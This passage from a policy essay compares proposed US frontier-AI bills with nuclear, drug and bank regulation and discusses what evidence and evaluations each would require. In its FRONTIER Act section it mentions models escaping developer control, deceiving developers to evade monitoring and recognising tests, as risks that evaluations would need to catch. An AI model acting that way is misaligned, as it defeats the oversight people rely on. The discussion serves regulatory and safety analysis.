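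Bank law gives supervisors a similar emergency power, but a bank can ask a court to lift the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the department's export controls, exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on hearings and court review. The preponderance standard that the Supreme Court confirmed in *Steadman* comes from those rules, so it would not apply.

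The same secrecy surrounds the government's wider programme for reviewing models before release. The programme is officially voluntary, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, questioned in July whether it really was. By October the government had still not released the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, noted that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it.

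A secret standard might stop some companies from training a model to pass a known test. But it also prevents other developers from designing evaluations to meet the standard, and researchers from checking whether the evaluations measure the right thing. Drug companies learned to run better trials partly because the FDA told them what a good trial was.

### The FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits and risks

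Members of Congress have tried to specify what the June order left out. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), puts companies into tiers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also undergo what the bill calls an assessment, in which a private organisation licensed by the Commerce Department reviews whether its framework, governance and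 precautions are good enough.

The audit resembles what SB 53 requires, but the assessment also tests the framework itself. The groups at Oyster Creek wanted this kind of review of General Electric's thickness limit but could not get it.

The bill's test for whether the precautions are good enough is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning mitigation "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the likelihood and size of each. The company therefore has to ensure only that the balance is favourable, which is not a strict safety standard.

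Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below 5%, because its benefits would outweigh the risk. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the limit falls to 0.05%. Reactor law does not allow this trade-off between benefits and risk.

The definition in the FRONTIER Act resembles drug law in weighing benefits against risks, but a drug company must first prove the benefit to the FDA in well-controlled investigations. The Act refers only to "anticipated" benefits, so a developer might offset a real risk with an optimistic forecast about curing diseases. The comparison would be fairer if assessors required evidence for the benefits as well as the risks, though a general-purpose model has too many uses for any set of trials to cover.

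The bill's definition of catastrophic risk indicates fairly clearly which evaluations it would call for. The risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "assistance that is not publicly available". An assessor applying that condition would need to know what people can do without the model, so the natural evidence is an uplift trial with a comparison group that has only internet access.

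The definition also covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or that escapes the control of its developer or user. An uplift trial can't measure either behaviour. Assessors would have to give the model a simulated network to attack, and put it in situations where it could evade its monitoring. They would face the same difficulties as Anthropic's misalignment argument, including the possibility that the model recognises that it is being tested.

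Developers would also have to tell incidents apart from test results. Under the bill, it is a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not when this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The exception keeps developers from being punished for looking hard for problems. It might also leave out an important early warning, since deception is most likely to come to light in a carefully designed test.

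The bill leaves the choice of methods mostly to the assessors. To get a licence, an organisation must submit its benchmarks and metrics, and the Commerce Department must find that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. For misalignment, nobody yet has methods that could support such a finding. The department could refuse every applicant or accept the best available methods as adequate.

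An organisation can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out not to have met the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. It can also lose its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete. Both rules give organisations a reason to be careful, although the first takes effect only after a failure.

Policy Gradients notes that the Commerce Secretary can also suspend a model's development or deployment. The natural ground for such an order is an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending". The government would have to make the case while the company carried on, as a bank does. The Secretary and the company could disagree about whether a 1% chance of a catastrophe next month was "impending", just as bankers and examiners can disagree about whether harm is "likely".

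The July bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and still relies on independent organisations, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Approval or inspectors: the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

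Two stricter proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, going by the date on his press release (Targeted News Service). Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the same week. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

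| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What does a developer need before release? | No approval, though the government can block a dangerous model | Approval | To meet government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |
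| Closest older standard | Drug law's weighing of benefits and risks in the July text, with emergency powers like a bank supervisor's | A drug approval or reactor licence | Bank supervision, with reactor-style safety requirements |
| What evaluations would it call for? | Comparisons with publicly available help; tests of hacking and loss of control | Tests of each model before release | Tests before internal use as well as release; repeated measurements of how fast abilities grow |

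Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the developer, because nobody could release an advanced model without approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of truly independent monitors working inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

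Writing the system into law would improve on the June order if it gave companies a published standard and a way to challenge a refusal. The outcome would then depend on what the developer had to show. If the regulator demanded substantial evidence in the FDA's sense, the developer would need a controlled trial for each model, and the first large laboratory trial took four people more than a year. If it demanded reasonable assurance, the developer could combine different kinds of evidence in one argument, but the regulator would need a way to decide when the argument was good enough. The NRC denied Oklo a reactor licence without having to show that the reactor was dangerous, and an AI regulator could refuse a developer in the same way.

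The SAFE AI Act takes a different approach to evidence. It would send government evaluators into the companies to test models before the developer used them internally, not just before release. This would cover models like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company used but did not plan to release. The evaluators would work much like bank examiners, except that the developer would also have to meet safety standards set by the government.

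The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The centre could instead limit what goes into development, such as computing power, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues argue that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Limits on computing power would be fairly easy to check because inspectors can count chips and the hours they run. A limit on the growth of capabilities would need an agreed measure of capability. On Anthropic's test of whether a model could replace its researchers, Model 2 scored 8 points higher than Mythos Preview but 12.5 points higher than the newer Mythos 5, so the measured growth would depend on which earlier model inspectors used as the baseline.

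The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. In those cases it would hold developers responsible after the harm, whereas SB 1047 tried to do so beforehand, and an injured person might not have to prove that the developer was careless. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors seem to differ a little on the purpose of the pre-release rules. Maloy, the only Republican among them, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework", which is a standard of conduct, while the draft's requirement that models themselves meet safety standards concerns the outcome.

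Other drafts have stayed closer to reasonable care. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and a provision overriding state AI laws. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

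None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

Even if the SAFE AI Act passed in March 2027, most of its measures would not start until September 2028, because the draft delays them by 18 months. Several new generations of models could appear before then. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would begin almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For the first year and a half, the government would have to identify that danger itself, mostly without the tests and inspectors that the rest of the law would provide.
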